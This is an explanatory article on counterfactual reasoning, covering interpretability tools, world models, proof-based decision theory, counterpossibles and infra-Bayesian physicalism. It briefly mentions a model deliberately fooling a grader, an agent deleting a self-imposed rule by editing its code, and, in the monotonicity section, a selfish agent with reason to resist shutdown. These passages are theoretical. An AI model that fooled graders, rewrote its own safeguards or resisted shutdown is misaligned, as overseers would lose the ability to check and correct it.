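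The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The study excluded activation patching and steering because these come close to running the experiment. In a post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive, and checking them by experiment where possible. They add that more sophisticated behaviour, such as deliberately fooling a grader, might be easier for the tools to detect.

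Models can learn to predict how edits will affect their own behaviour. After training on CHIVE's results, Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model predicted new cases substantially better than before, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. This doesn't seem to involve introspection, because when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies the same pipeline to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, to produce training data.

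### Checking answers in simulated physics

With a physics simulator, we can check a counterfactual by rerunning the same moment with the same hidden forces and a different action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses such reruns to test networks that predict what a scene will look like after an action. In its main example, the action sets a boat's heading while an unseen current pushes the boat. An ordinary world model can predict only the average result over all possible currents, even after we have seen where the boat went.

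The paper's method adds the observed outcome to the model's predictions. If μ(a) is the average outcome that the model predicts for action a, and y is what actually happened, the estimate for another action a′ is

y + μ(a′) − μ(a).

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will end up 10 metres east with one heading and 4 metres east with another. The boat takes the first heading and ends up 13 metres east, so the current apparently added 3 metres. With the second heading, it would have ended up about 7 metres east.

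This noise coupling assumes that the current would have added the same amount whatever the boat's heading. The paper proves that this is nearly true over short times if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Each can then change the other's effect only by first moving the boat. The resulting error, as a share of the disturbance's variance, shrinks with the square of the time step.

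In four simulated environments, the method explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, compared with 38–46% for the same networks without the correction. In a planning test, it found an action that would have reached the goal in 35–69% of cases. A planner given the simulator's exact rules but not the observed outcome did so in 14–23%.

The method can fail when objects collide, or when the disturbance multiplies the action. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of the commanded movement on average, but this time a command of 10 moves the boat only 5 metres. The motor delivered 50%, so a command of 20 would have moved the boat 10 metres. The formula instead gives 5 + 16 − 8 = 13 metres.

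Ordinary data can't confirm that the formula is safe to use. Let U be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose one action leads to U, and another leads either always to U or always to 1 − U. Both possibilities produce the same data, but in the second case the formula's average squared error is four times that of a prediction that ignores the observed outcome. A perfect generative model doesn't help, because we can relabel its noise separately for each action without changing its predictions.

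This limits what we can learn from reusing a video generator's noise, as *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes. The method branches a generated video at a chosen step, changes the actions and keeps the noise, which is known exactly because the model generated the original video. This gives an exact answer about the generator, but the generator's noise needn't correspond to any fixed feature of the simulated world. Ma and colleagues therefore plan to copy the state of a real simulator at the branching step and use the simulator's output to train and test the generator. They have not yet reported experiments.

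In *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rovai (2026) instead stores a scene as a log of changes. To answer a counterfactual, the program copies the log up to a chosen moment, makes the change and continues by fixed rules. For questions about removing an object, it takes a shortcut by tracing each collision back through the earlier collisions of the objects involved. If the removed object appears anywhere in that history, the program concludes that the collision would not have happened.

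Rovai tested this on CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, using written annotations instead of the videos. Rovai's program answered 59.85% of the counterfactual questions correctly. An earlier system with a purpose-built physics solver scored 42.2%, and ALOE, a neural network from 2021, scored 75.6%. Removing an object can allow new collisions that aren't in the log, and the program can only guess at these. The program also assumes that every earlier collision mattered, although an object that received only a slight knock might have hit its target anyway.

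Video generators that start from real scenes usually can't be checked against a second run of the same scene. *What-If World* (2026) instead tests nine of them on 319 pairs of driving and robotics scenarios that differ in one physical variable. It finds that a model can produce two plausible videos but get the difference between them wrong. A survey from June 2026, *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, concludes that interactive video models still rely mainly on statistical correlations.

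Some robotics tests check whether a simulator predicts success too often. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes MiraBench, which includes actions that should fail, such as reaching for an object the robot can't grasp. A simulator that shows these actions succeeding will mislead anyone who uses it to train or evaluate a robot. The problem of the two boxes may be one cause. If the training videos mostly show skilled operators, who attempt a grasp only when it is likely to work, then the attempt itself is evidence that the grasp will succeed.

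## Logical counterfactuals about what an algorithm outputs

The methods described so far change something in a particular place, such as a tape cell, an activation or a prompt. But many machines can run the same algorithm, and we may want to know what would have happened if the algorithm had given a different output on all of them.

Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both compute 17 × 24, which is 408. If a cosmic ray had flipped a bit in the Paris calculator, it might have shown 409, and the one in Tokyo would still have shown 408. But if 17 × 24 *were* 409, both would presumably have shown 409.

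The "if" clause of a counterfactual can be possible, as in "if the cosmic ray had struck", or impossible, as in "if 17 × 24 had been 409". A counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is a counterpossible, and a counterpossible about mathematics or computation is a logical counterfactual. What a deterministic program outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact. So if a program outputs 0 on some input, "if this program had output 1 on that input" is a logical counterfactual, provided "this program" means the original and not an edited version.

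### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows why this matters with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two identical deterministic programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

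We could work out what the left program should do by intervening on its physical action. Neither machine affects the other, so the right program's action stays the same. If the right program cooperates with probability p, the left one gets 2p by cooperating and 2p + 1 by defecting. Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions in this way, therefore recommends defecting. We could instead change the output of the algorithm that both machines run, so that both actions change together.

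| What we change | Left program's payoff if it cooperates | Left program's payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| The left machine's action | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| The algorithm's output | 2 | 1 |

Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed evaluating choices by changing the algorithm's output, a central idea of updateless decision theory (UDT).

Many decision theorists think that defecting is rational here, because neither program's action affects the other's. Soares and Fallenstein object that this reasoning relies on impossible cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. Each counterfactual is right for some question. For example, if a hardware fault had made the left machine cooperate, the right machine would have carried on as before. The dispute is about which counterfactual should guide a choice.

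The opponent doesn't have to be an exact copy. Suppose it makes the same choice as the agent with probability q and the opposite choice otherwise. If we change the algorithm's output and let the opponent respond, cooperating yields 2q on average and defecting yields 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better whenever q is above 3/4. At q = 0.8, cooperating yields 1.6 and defecting yields 1.4. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could face such a dilemma with its own programmers, who might predict its choice with 90% accuracy because they know how it works.

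### Logical graphs

One way to define a change to an algorithm's output is to add the algorithm to a causal graph. In the logical graph for the dilemma, a node A() stands for the algorithm's output. Arrows run from A() to both programs' actions, and from the actions to the payoff. The usual do-operator can then set A() to "cooperate", which changes both actions. In a programming language, this would mean overriding every call to a function instead of a single call.

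The hard part is constructing the graph, because someone has to recognise the algorithm in the physical processes that carry it out, even when the opponent's program is written in another language or deliberately obscured. No general method can decide whether two programs compute the same function. If the opponent copies the agent only 80% of the time, the graph also has to separate the copying from the source of randomness.

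Even with every copy labelled, we need a rule for how changing one mathematical fact changes others. If 17 × 24 were 409, would 17 × 25 be 426 (17 more) or still 425? In a causal model, the equations determine which variables respond to a change. Arithmetic doesn't determine which product responds to the other, since we can derive either from the other. Similarly, a second agent may base its decisions on a rough model of the first agent without running the first agent's algorithm. It is unclear how the second agent's output should change when we change the output of that algorithm.

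### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's second approach treats the whole world as a program E() that computes an outcome, without using a graph. The agent's program A(), which computes an action, is somewhere inside E(). To find what would follow from an action a, we look for proofs that start from the assumption A() = a. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express claims about programs if we encode the programs as numbers.

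The resulting algorithm, proof-based UDT, takes descriptions of E() and A(), a list of possible outcomes from best to worst, and a list of actions. It works as follows:

1. Take the best outcome o that it has not yet tried.
2. For each action a in turn, check whether there is a proof that if A() = a, then E() = o. Return the first action that has such a proof.
3. If no action has one, go back to step 1. If no outcomes are left, return the first action on the list.

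In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If A() is the proof search itself, it makes three checks.

| Claim | Is there a proof? |
|---|---|
| If A() = cooperate, then E() = 3 | No |
| If A() = defect, then E() = 3 | No |
| If A() = cooperate, then E() = 2 | Yes |

The algorithm returns "cooperate". Nobody has to mark where the opponent's copy of A() is, because a proof about E() must account for everything in E() that affects the outcome. The algorithm also cooperates if the opponent's program is written in another language, as long as there is a proof that it gives the same output as A().

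No computer can always tell that a proof doesn't exist, so Soares and Fallenstein assume an oracle that can. They intend the algorithm as a definition of the best choice, not a practical method. It doesn't handle chance, and it can fail when the proofs it needs don't exist. This may happen if other agents are also searching for proofs about what it will do.

### When a false premise proves anything

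The "if" in these proofs is material implication, which is true whenever the "if" clause is false. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong with a program A() that always outputs Low. The outcome E() is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Suppose we use proof-based UDT to find the best action available to this program. We can easily prove that A() is not Med, which implies that if A() = Med, then E() = 3. If the search tries Med before High, it therefore returns Med, even though High is better. If it tries High first, it correctly returns High, but only because of the order of the list.

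*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) calls such implications spurious counterfactuals. They hold because the agent does not take the action, not because of any connection between the action and the outcome.

Spurious counterfactuals can't cause a bad choice when A() is the proof search itself, running on a description of its own code. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the search doesn't return some action a. Then it also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The search tries that outcome first, so it returns either a or an earlier action with a proof of the same outcome. It can't return a, because Peano arithmetic would then have proved something false. It therefore returns the earlier action and, because it does take that action, gets the best outcome. If no proof rules out any action, none of the implications the search finds are spurious.

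*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* reduces the idea to two sentences, an "action" A and an "outcome" O. A is true exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that A implies O. If O is the same sentence as A, the proof is trivial, so both are true. If O is "A is false", a proof that A implies O would amount to a proof that A is false, but its existence would make A true. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it has no such proof, which makes A false and O again true. In both cases, A has the truth value that makes O true, although neither sentence causes the other in the ordinary sense.

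These results guarantee a good choice, but they don't make proof search a good definition of counterfactuals. The search can still find spurious implications about the actions it rejects, and it is unreliable for questions about programs other than the one running the search. We want to ask what would have happened if some program inside a world model had given a different output, and proof search got that kind of question wrong for the program that always outputs Low.

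### Taking 5 instead of 10

A slightly different proof search can make an agent choose the lower payoff. Benson-Tilsen describes an agent that finds one provable payoff for each action and then takes the action with the highest payoff. The argument that this agent takes 5 when choosing between 5 and 10 uses Löb's theorem, which says that if we can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", we can prove S.

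1. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes 5.
2. Then it is provable that the agent doesn't take 10, and so also that if it takes 10, it gets 0.
3. If the agent checks for this claim before the correct one, it records a payoff of 0 for taking 10. It records 5 for taking 5, so it takes 5.
4. We have now proved that if it is provable that the agent takes 5, then it takes 5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent takes 5, so it does.

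The argument works only if the agent provably checks for the payoff of 0 first. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are. Proof-based UDT does this by working down from the best outcome.

### Attempts to block spurious proofs

Vladimir Nesov proposed a more direct safeguard, known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent looks at payoffs, it checks whether there is a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Since this would make the proof's conclusion false, no such proof can exist if Peano arithmetic proves only truths. The agent therefore never uses the rule, but having it prevents spurious counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent deliberately limits its knowledge of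 itself, and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) adapts the chicken rule for an agent that has no oracle and checks proofs in order of length. Suppose the shortest proof that fixes an action's payoff has n steps. Any proof that the agent won't take that action must be longer, because if it had n steps or fewer, the agent would have found it and taken the action. So the agent settles on a payoff before it can derive a spurious one from the fact that it won't take the action.

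*Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that the rule creates its own problems. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for not crossing. If it crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent uses the kind of proof search that avoids the mistake with 5 and 10.

Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing leads to something better. The two proofs contradict each other, so arithmetic is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10, so the agent does not cross.

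Staying put is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have blown up is strange, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. The essay also considers an agent that weighs probabilities and has a chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. The agent concludes from a similar proof that crossing would end in an explosion, and it refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001.

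A reader defends the agent's reasoning because crossing really would show that its logic had failed. The author replies with a comparison to chess. To evaluate a move, we work out what would follow from it, without assuming that only a mad player would make it and that the rest of the game would go badly as a result. The comparison is convincing because, with that assumption, a move might look mad just because we had already rejected it.

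Scott Garrabrant suggested using proof length to identify genuine counterfactuals. Roughly, Y counts as a consequence of X if the proof from X to Y is much shorter than any disproof of X. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if there is a proof that action 1 yields 10.

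If the agent took action 1, there would be a proof that it gets 10, and therefore a proof that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof exists only if arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case the agent gets 0. So there is a short proof that action 1 leads to 0. There is no disproof of "the agent takes action 1", because a disproof would also yield a proof that action 1 leads to 10, and the agent would then take action 1. Garrabrant's criterion therefore implies that the agent would have got 0 if it had taken action 1, although arithmetic is consistent and the world would have given it 10.

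We can avoid all these circular proofs by replacing the agent. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* defines an operator that copies the agent's program but makes the copy return a fixed action in the situation in question. We then run the world with this copy in the agent's place. For the choice between 5 and 10, this gives the right payoffs. But as a reader points out, the operator is essentially a causal do-operator. It replaces the agent only where someone has marked the agent's place, so we can no longer find other copies of the agent through proofs.

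The essay acknowledges a drawback when agents can read each other's code. Suppose an opponent cooperates only if doing so makes the agent cooperate. The operator replaces the agent with a program whose choice is fixed, so the opponent has nothing to gain by cooperating and defects. The agent concludes that the opponent will defect whatever the agent does, and defects too.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) notes that an agent can easily pass the Troll Bridge test if its decision theory starts with a notion of causal or logical counterfactuals. Such an agent can accept the proof about the bridge without treating its conclusion as a fact about what would have happened. But someone then has to supply the counterfactuals, which the proof search was supposed to provide.

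### Can a counterpossible be false?

Philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles can be informative. In Lewis's theory, we evaluate a counterfactual by looking only at possible worlds where its "if" clause is true. A counterpossible has no such worlds, so nothing can make it false, and it is vacuously true.

In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson defends the result that every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) is true. One of his arguments starts from the principle that if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. If A is impossible, it could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B is. By the principle, B would then hold if A did.

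This conflicts with most people's reactions to a well-known example. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which mathematicians later proved impossible. It sounds true that sick children in South America would not have cared if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, and false that they would have. Williamson attributes this reaction to our useful but fallible habit of treating "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" as incompatible, which works only when A is possible.

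If he is right, counterpossibles can't guide a choice, because "if this algorithm had output 'defect', it would have got 3" is just as true as "if this algorithm had output 'defect', it would have got 1". Proof search has a similar problem when it starts from a false premise.

Jenny (2018) argues in *Counterpossibles in Science* that mathematicians need counterpossibles that can be false. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence of predicate logic is valid, whether an arbitrary program halts, or whether an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic is true. If an algorithm could decide validity, another could decide halting, but arithmetical truth would still be undecidable. Textbooks use such conditionals to explain what it means for one problem to be reducible to another. If all such conditionals were true, every undecidable problem would be reducible to every other, and the theory of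 relative computability would have nothing to study.

The formal theory uses an oracle machine, which is a Turing machine connected to a device that answers every question about, say, validity. With these answers, a program can solve the halting problem but can't decide arithmetical truth. Jenny thinks it would misrepresent the researchers' meaning to say that the conditionals are really about oracle machines, which don't involve an impossible algorithm.

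Jenny's example is strong evidence that some counterpossibles are informative, but it doesn't show how to evaluate others, such as "If this program had output 1." That counterpossible lacks what the oracle provides, which is an exact specification of what to add to the machine and what to leave alone.

A common way to allow false counterpossibles is to add impossible worlds, where impossible things are true. Daniel Nolan suggested that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, so that ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual logic. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) also divides the worlds that aren't genuinely possible. In some, gold has atomic number 50, which contradicts its nature, but classical logic still applies, so we can reason about such gold in the usual way. In others, classical logic fails too, so "A" can be true while "A or B" is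 false.

Their system includes a function that selects the relevant worlds for each "if" clause. The axioms limit the selection but don't determine it. For a counterfactual about a program's output, the function would have to specify which copies, predictions and other mathematical facts change along with that output. Impossible worlds therefore let us state which facts change, but they don't help us work out which ones do.

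### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein developed from UDT, depends on such answers. It recommends the action that would have the best results if the agent's decision algorithm recommended it. In the notation of Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, slightly simplified, the value of an action a is

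Σ P(s ‖ δ recommends a) · V(a, s), summed over states of the world s.

Here δ is the agent's algorithm, V(a, s) is the value of taking action a in state s, and P(s ‖ X) is the probability of s if we suppose that X is true. Causal decision theory uses the same formula, but X is only the claim that the agent takes action a.

Suppose a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. If your algorithm had recommended something different, she would probably have predicted that, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Now suppose smoking is harmless, but some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. A different recommendation from your algorithm would not have changed whether you have the lesion, so the theory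 recommends smoking if you enjoy it.

To reach these verdicts, the theory needs a way to tell what depends on the algorithm. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge that a full specification of the theory needs non-trivial logical counterfactuals. Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because "the agent's algorithm" has two readings. It can mean the particular algorithm the agent actually has, which could not have given a different output, just as the number eight could not have been nine. It can also mean whichever algorithm the agent has, and the agent could have had a different one, just as the number of planets could have been nine. On the second reading, no impossible world is needed, and Kocurek argues that the theory still gives its intended verdicts.

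This reading suits people, who rarely know their own decision procedure. An AI system that can read its source code may be certain that it would have the same algorithm whatever that algorithm recommended. The two readings then coincide, and the counterfactual again has a logically impossible antecedent. The same problem arises when we ask about a particular program in a world model.

Wolfgang Schwarz raised the further worry that impossible suppositions could violate the laws of probability. If we suppose that A is both true and false, A and "not A" each seem to get probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the "not" in the agent's supposition needn't mean the same as the "not" in the laws of probability. On his view, we evaluate a counterpossible by reinterpreting its words so that the "if" clause can be true, then checking whether the rest is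 true under that interpretation.

This keeps the probabilities consistent, but we still have to choose the interpretation. Kocurek accepts that the choice depends on context. He also suggests that artificial agents could learn which dependencies to assume by seeing which lead to the best results. That might produce useful decisions, but agents could learn different counterfactuals for the same program from different tasks.

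### Letting the source code differ

We can also try to avoid impossible worlds. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is program A, does X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. Since A outputs X, it is contradictory to suppose that the robot ran A and did Y.

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what A will output, so it can treat X and Y as open possibilities and reason about what each implies. Proof-based UDT fits this view. But once the robot knows that it did X, assuming that it did Y implies anything. Whether an implication is informative therefore depends on how much the reasoner has worked out. An observer who has already computed the robot's output can't use these implications to judge whether it chose well. The robot can also still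 be misled by spurious proofs.

Another view is that the robot's source code depends on its policy, meaning the action it would take in response to each possible observation. If it had done Y, its code would have been a different program, B. This is consistent, but it requires the past to differ too, because the programmers would have had to write B instead of A. Dorr similarly keeps the laws of nature fixed and lets the past vary.

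The main objection is that infinitely many programs would have done Y, and nothing determines which of them is B. We could choose the one closest to A, such as A with an added line that makes it do Y in this situation. But this is the operator that replaces the agent with a copy whose action is fixed, and it has the same problem when opponents can read the code.

We could instead choose the program that the robot would most probably have had, given that it did Y. But this can also change the robot's surroundings. Suppose the robot has chosen many times between a left path that pays 10 and a right path that pays 5, and has learned to go left. A well-designed robot with the same experience would hardly ever go right unless the right path now paid 100. If we choose the program this way, the robot could conclude that going right would have earned it 100.

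## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and which computations are running

To change an algorithm's output everywhere it runs, we have to know where it runs. In a logical graph, whoever draws the arrows specifies this. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent uses its beliefs about mathematics and physics to work out where the algorithm runs.

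The theory responds to a problem with AIXI, whose programs predict the agent's own observations. The laws of physics don't specify what a particular camera records, so a program that uses them also needs "bridge rules" to find the camera in the physical world and read off its pixels. Kosoy describes an odd result of this to Daniel Filan in the 2022 podcast episode *14 – Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If someone throws a towel over the camera, all its pixels turn black. This event is very simple to describe in terms of pixels, so a program needs only a few extra bits to predict that a constant of nature changes whenever it happens. AIXI therefore takes this possibility seriously, even though it is very complicated in terms of physics, where the laws of nature would have to refer to one camera.

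A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from no particular viewpoint. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the universe where that code is running.

### Beliefs about computation and physics together

Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the output of every program and the state of the physical universe, where a "state" can be a whole history. The agent doesn't know the results of most computations, so it also considers possibilities in which some results are wrong, such as 7 × 9 being 42. Different hypotheses can describe the physical state in different terms, such as atoms or quantum fields.

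The two parts are usually linked. Before a computer displays the result of a long calculation, the agent may be unsure what the result is and what the screen will show, but confident that they will match.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If the agent has no basis for assigning a probability to a program outputting 1, the set includes a distribution for every possible probability of that output, from 0 to 1. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. The agent judges each option by its highest expected loss across the distributions in the set.

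This makes it easy to define a counterfactual about a computation. We suppose that a program outputs 1 by keeping only the distributions in which it does so with probability 1.

### The bridge transform

According to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a universe runs a program if a different output from the program would have required a different physical state. The bridge transform makes this precise. It takes a hypothesis about the programs' outputs y and the physical state x, and returns a set of beliefs about y, x and α, the set of possible outputs that the physical state does not rule out.

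The simplest case has one physical bit, such as a light that is on or off, and one program that outputs a bit. If α is {0, 1}, nothing physical depends on the program's output, so the program isn't running. If α is {0} or {1}, the physical state determines the output, so the program is running.

The bridge transform returns every belief about y, α and x that passes two tests:

1. The actual output y is always in α.
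2. We can reassign the outputs in any way, such as changing every 0 to 1, and discard the cases where the new output isn't in α. The remaining probabilities for y and x must still belong to the original hypothesis.

Discarding cases can leave probabilities that add up to less than 1. The theory allows this, and any hypothesis that contains a distribution also contains all smaller versions of it.

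Suppose the agent knows nothing about the output but is sure that the light copies it, and that the output is 0 and the light is off. If α were {0, 1}, changing the output to 1 would give an output of 1 with the light off, which the hypothesis rules out. So α must be {0}, and the program is running.

Now suppose a fair coin controls the light, whatever the program outputs. Changing the output leaves the coin fair, so α can be {0, 1}. But α can also be {0}, because changing the output to 1 then produces only cases we discard. Since α can take either value, the program may or may not be running.

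There are also intermediate cases. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the program runs with probability at least

1 − Σ min(P(x | output 0), P(x | output 1)), summed over physical states x.

The sum measures how much the two distributions over physical states overlap.

| How the light behaves | Chance that it is on, if the output is 0 | Chance that it is on, if the output is 1 | Program runs with probability at least |
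|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches the output 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Follows a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The figure in the second row is 0.8 because such a light behaves exactly like one that copies the output 80% of the time and follows a fair coin flip otherwise.

The transform represents whether a universe runs a program on a given input, but not how many copies it runs. Kosoy defends this by asking how many copies are running on a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, a question that seems to have no principled answer.

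### Choosing a policy without a causal graph

The agent can apply the same test to itself, because its source code is also a program, which takes its past observations and actions as input and outputs its next action. In an example that Kosoy gives Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes first that its program responds to a red room by lifting the left hand, and then that it responds by lifting the right. If the physical universe differs between the two cases, the universe runs the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room.

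To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program's outputs agree with the policy and calculates the worst expected loss among the distributions that remain. It chooses the policy for which this loss is smallest. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, if a hypothesis links both machines' actions to the output of one program, supposing that the program outputs "cooperate" leaves only cases in which both machines cooperate. This doesn't require anyone to draw a causal graph or mark the opponent as a copy.

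Kosoy and Appel add a restriction to make learning possible. If someone could run the agent with false memories, and its policy had to cover those runs too, the agent could never rely on its memory. The policy therefore applies only to inputs with a continuous history. The universe must also have run the agent at every earlier point in that history, and each remembered action must be one that the agent would have taken. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative.

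The agent still has to learn which physical events depend on which computations. Suppose a program outputs 0 and a light is off. The hypotheses "the light copies the output" and "the light is always off" both fit this observation, but only the first implies that the program is running. A record of the light correctly showing the results of many other programs would be evidence for the first hypothesis. Otherwise, the answer depends on the prior, as it does for the equal-output programs in Solomonoff induction. Kosoy wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows any link between computation and physics, but the original theory didn't define one.

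### Why one distribution is not enough

Kosoy says that if the agent has a single distribution, the bridge transform implies that more or less every program is always running. Suppose the agent gives outputs 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, and the light is always off. Nothing physical depends on the program, so α should be allowed to be {0, 1}. But if we change every 0 to 1, output 1 gets probability 1, while the agent's only distribution gives it 1/2. The belief fails the second test, so the program counts as running. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about the output, it also has a distribution in which the output is certainly 1, so the belief passes.

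The counterfactuals about policies also fail. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.1 to an action whose expected loss is 10. If we keep only the cases in which the agent takes that action, their probabilities add up to 0.1, so the calculated loss is 1. Unlikely actions therefore look better than they are, and an action that the agent is certain not to take has a loss of 0, the same as a perfect outcome. Proof-based agents make a similar mistake when a proof that they won't take an action implies that the action would have excellent results. The physicalist agent avoids this error because it has Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour, so its set contains a full distribution for each action.

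This works only if the set stays uncertain. If a program is certain to output 0 under a hypothesis, it counts as running even if no computer has ever run it. Whether a program is running then seems to depend on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned the output, something physical depends on that output. This reply covers facts the agent has learned, but not facts built into a hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether there is an objective fact about which computations are running.

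### The monotonicity problem

A physicalist agent's loss function depends only on what programs output and which of them are running. It can't refer directly to the physical state, because each hypothesis may describe that state in different terms. For example, an agent that values gliders in the Game of Life wants the universe to run computations of grids that contain gliders. The agent doesn't care what carries out these computations, so it values a simulation of something as much as the thing itself.

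Under the original bridge transform, an agent's choices can also be affected only by preferences for running programs, not by preferences against running them. The transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, as the example of the light that follows a coin shows. According to Kosoy, this is because any description of the universe might leave out finer details, which could depend on further programs. The agent assumes the worst, so if it wanted to prevent a computation, it would always have to assume that the computation was running anyway.

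The monotonicity principle requires that running more programs never increases the loss. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither experience must be at least as bad as any other outcome, and having both must be at least as good as any other. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. For an agent with wider concerns, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world full of suffering can never make things worse.

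Most people's values aren't like this. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the theory, or that we should accept the principle despite its strange implications. They argue that the principle might do little harm in practice, since it matters mainly when the alternative to destroying everything is even worse. But an AI system that handled those cases wrongly could do enormous harm.

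### Removing monotonicity

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a new version of the transform, the "conservative" bridge transform, with mathematics by Kosoy. It starts with the beliefs the original returns and keeps only those in which α is as large as possible, so that no more programs run than necessary. It then adds the beliefs we get by changing the outputs within α, and mixtures of all these. If a fair coin controls the light, α must now be {0, 1}, so the program is definitely not running. An agent can therefore prefer that a program not run, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the one that is best off.

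The drawback is that more information can now contradict an earlier conclusion instead of narrowing it down. Ogren gives an example with only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about a program's output, the new transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, although nothing physical has changed. Under the original transform, the agent would first have concluded that the program may or may not be running, which is compatible with later concluding that it is.

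A more detailed description of the universe can cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose a screen displays a program's output but is equally bright for every output. A hypothesis that describes only the brightness implies that the program definitely isn't running, but one that describes the pixels implies that it definitely is. Kosoy and Appel originally considered a similar change and expected it to interfere with learning. Nobody has shown that agents using either version can learn well, and Ogren calls this the theory's biggest gap.

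### Finding the user with PreDCA

PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, is Kosoy's proposal for using the theory to align an AI system. The AI would work out who its user is and what they want as follows:

1. Use the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs.
2. Identify the programs that are agents.
3. Find the AI's precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by following a different policy.
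4. Rule out precursors that are unlikely to be the user, such as distant aliens running simulations.
5. Infer the user's utility function and choose the policy that best satisfies it.

To test whether program G is an agent with utility function U, we compare its policy with randomly chosen ones. Its score is

−log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as G according to U) − K(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G, and describing U takes 4 bits, the score is 10 − 4 = 6. Without the last term, a table would count as an excellent agent whose goal was to be exactly the table it is.

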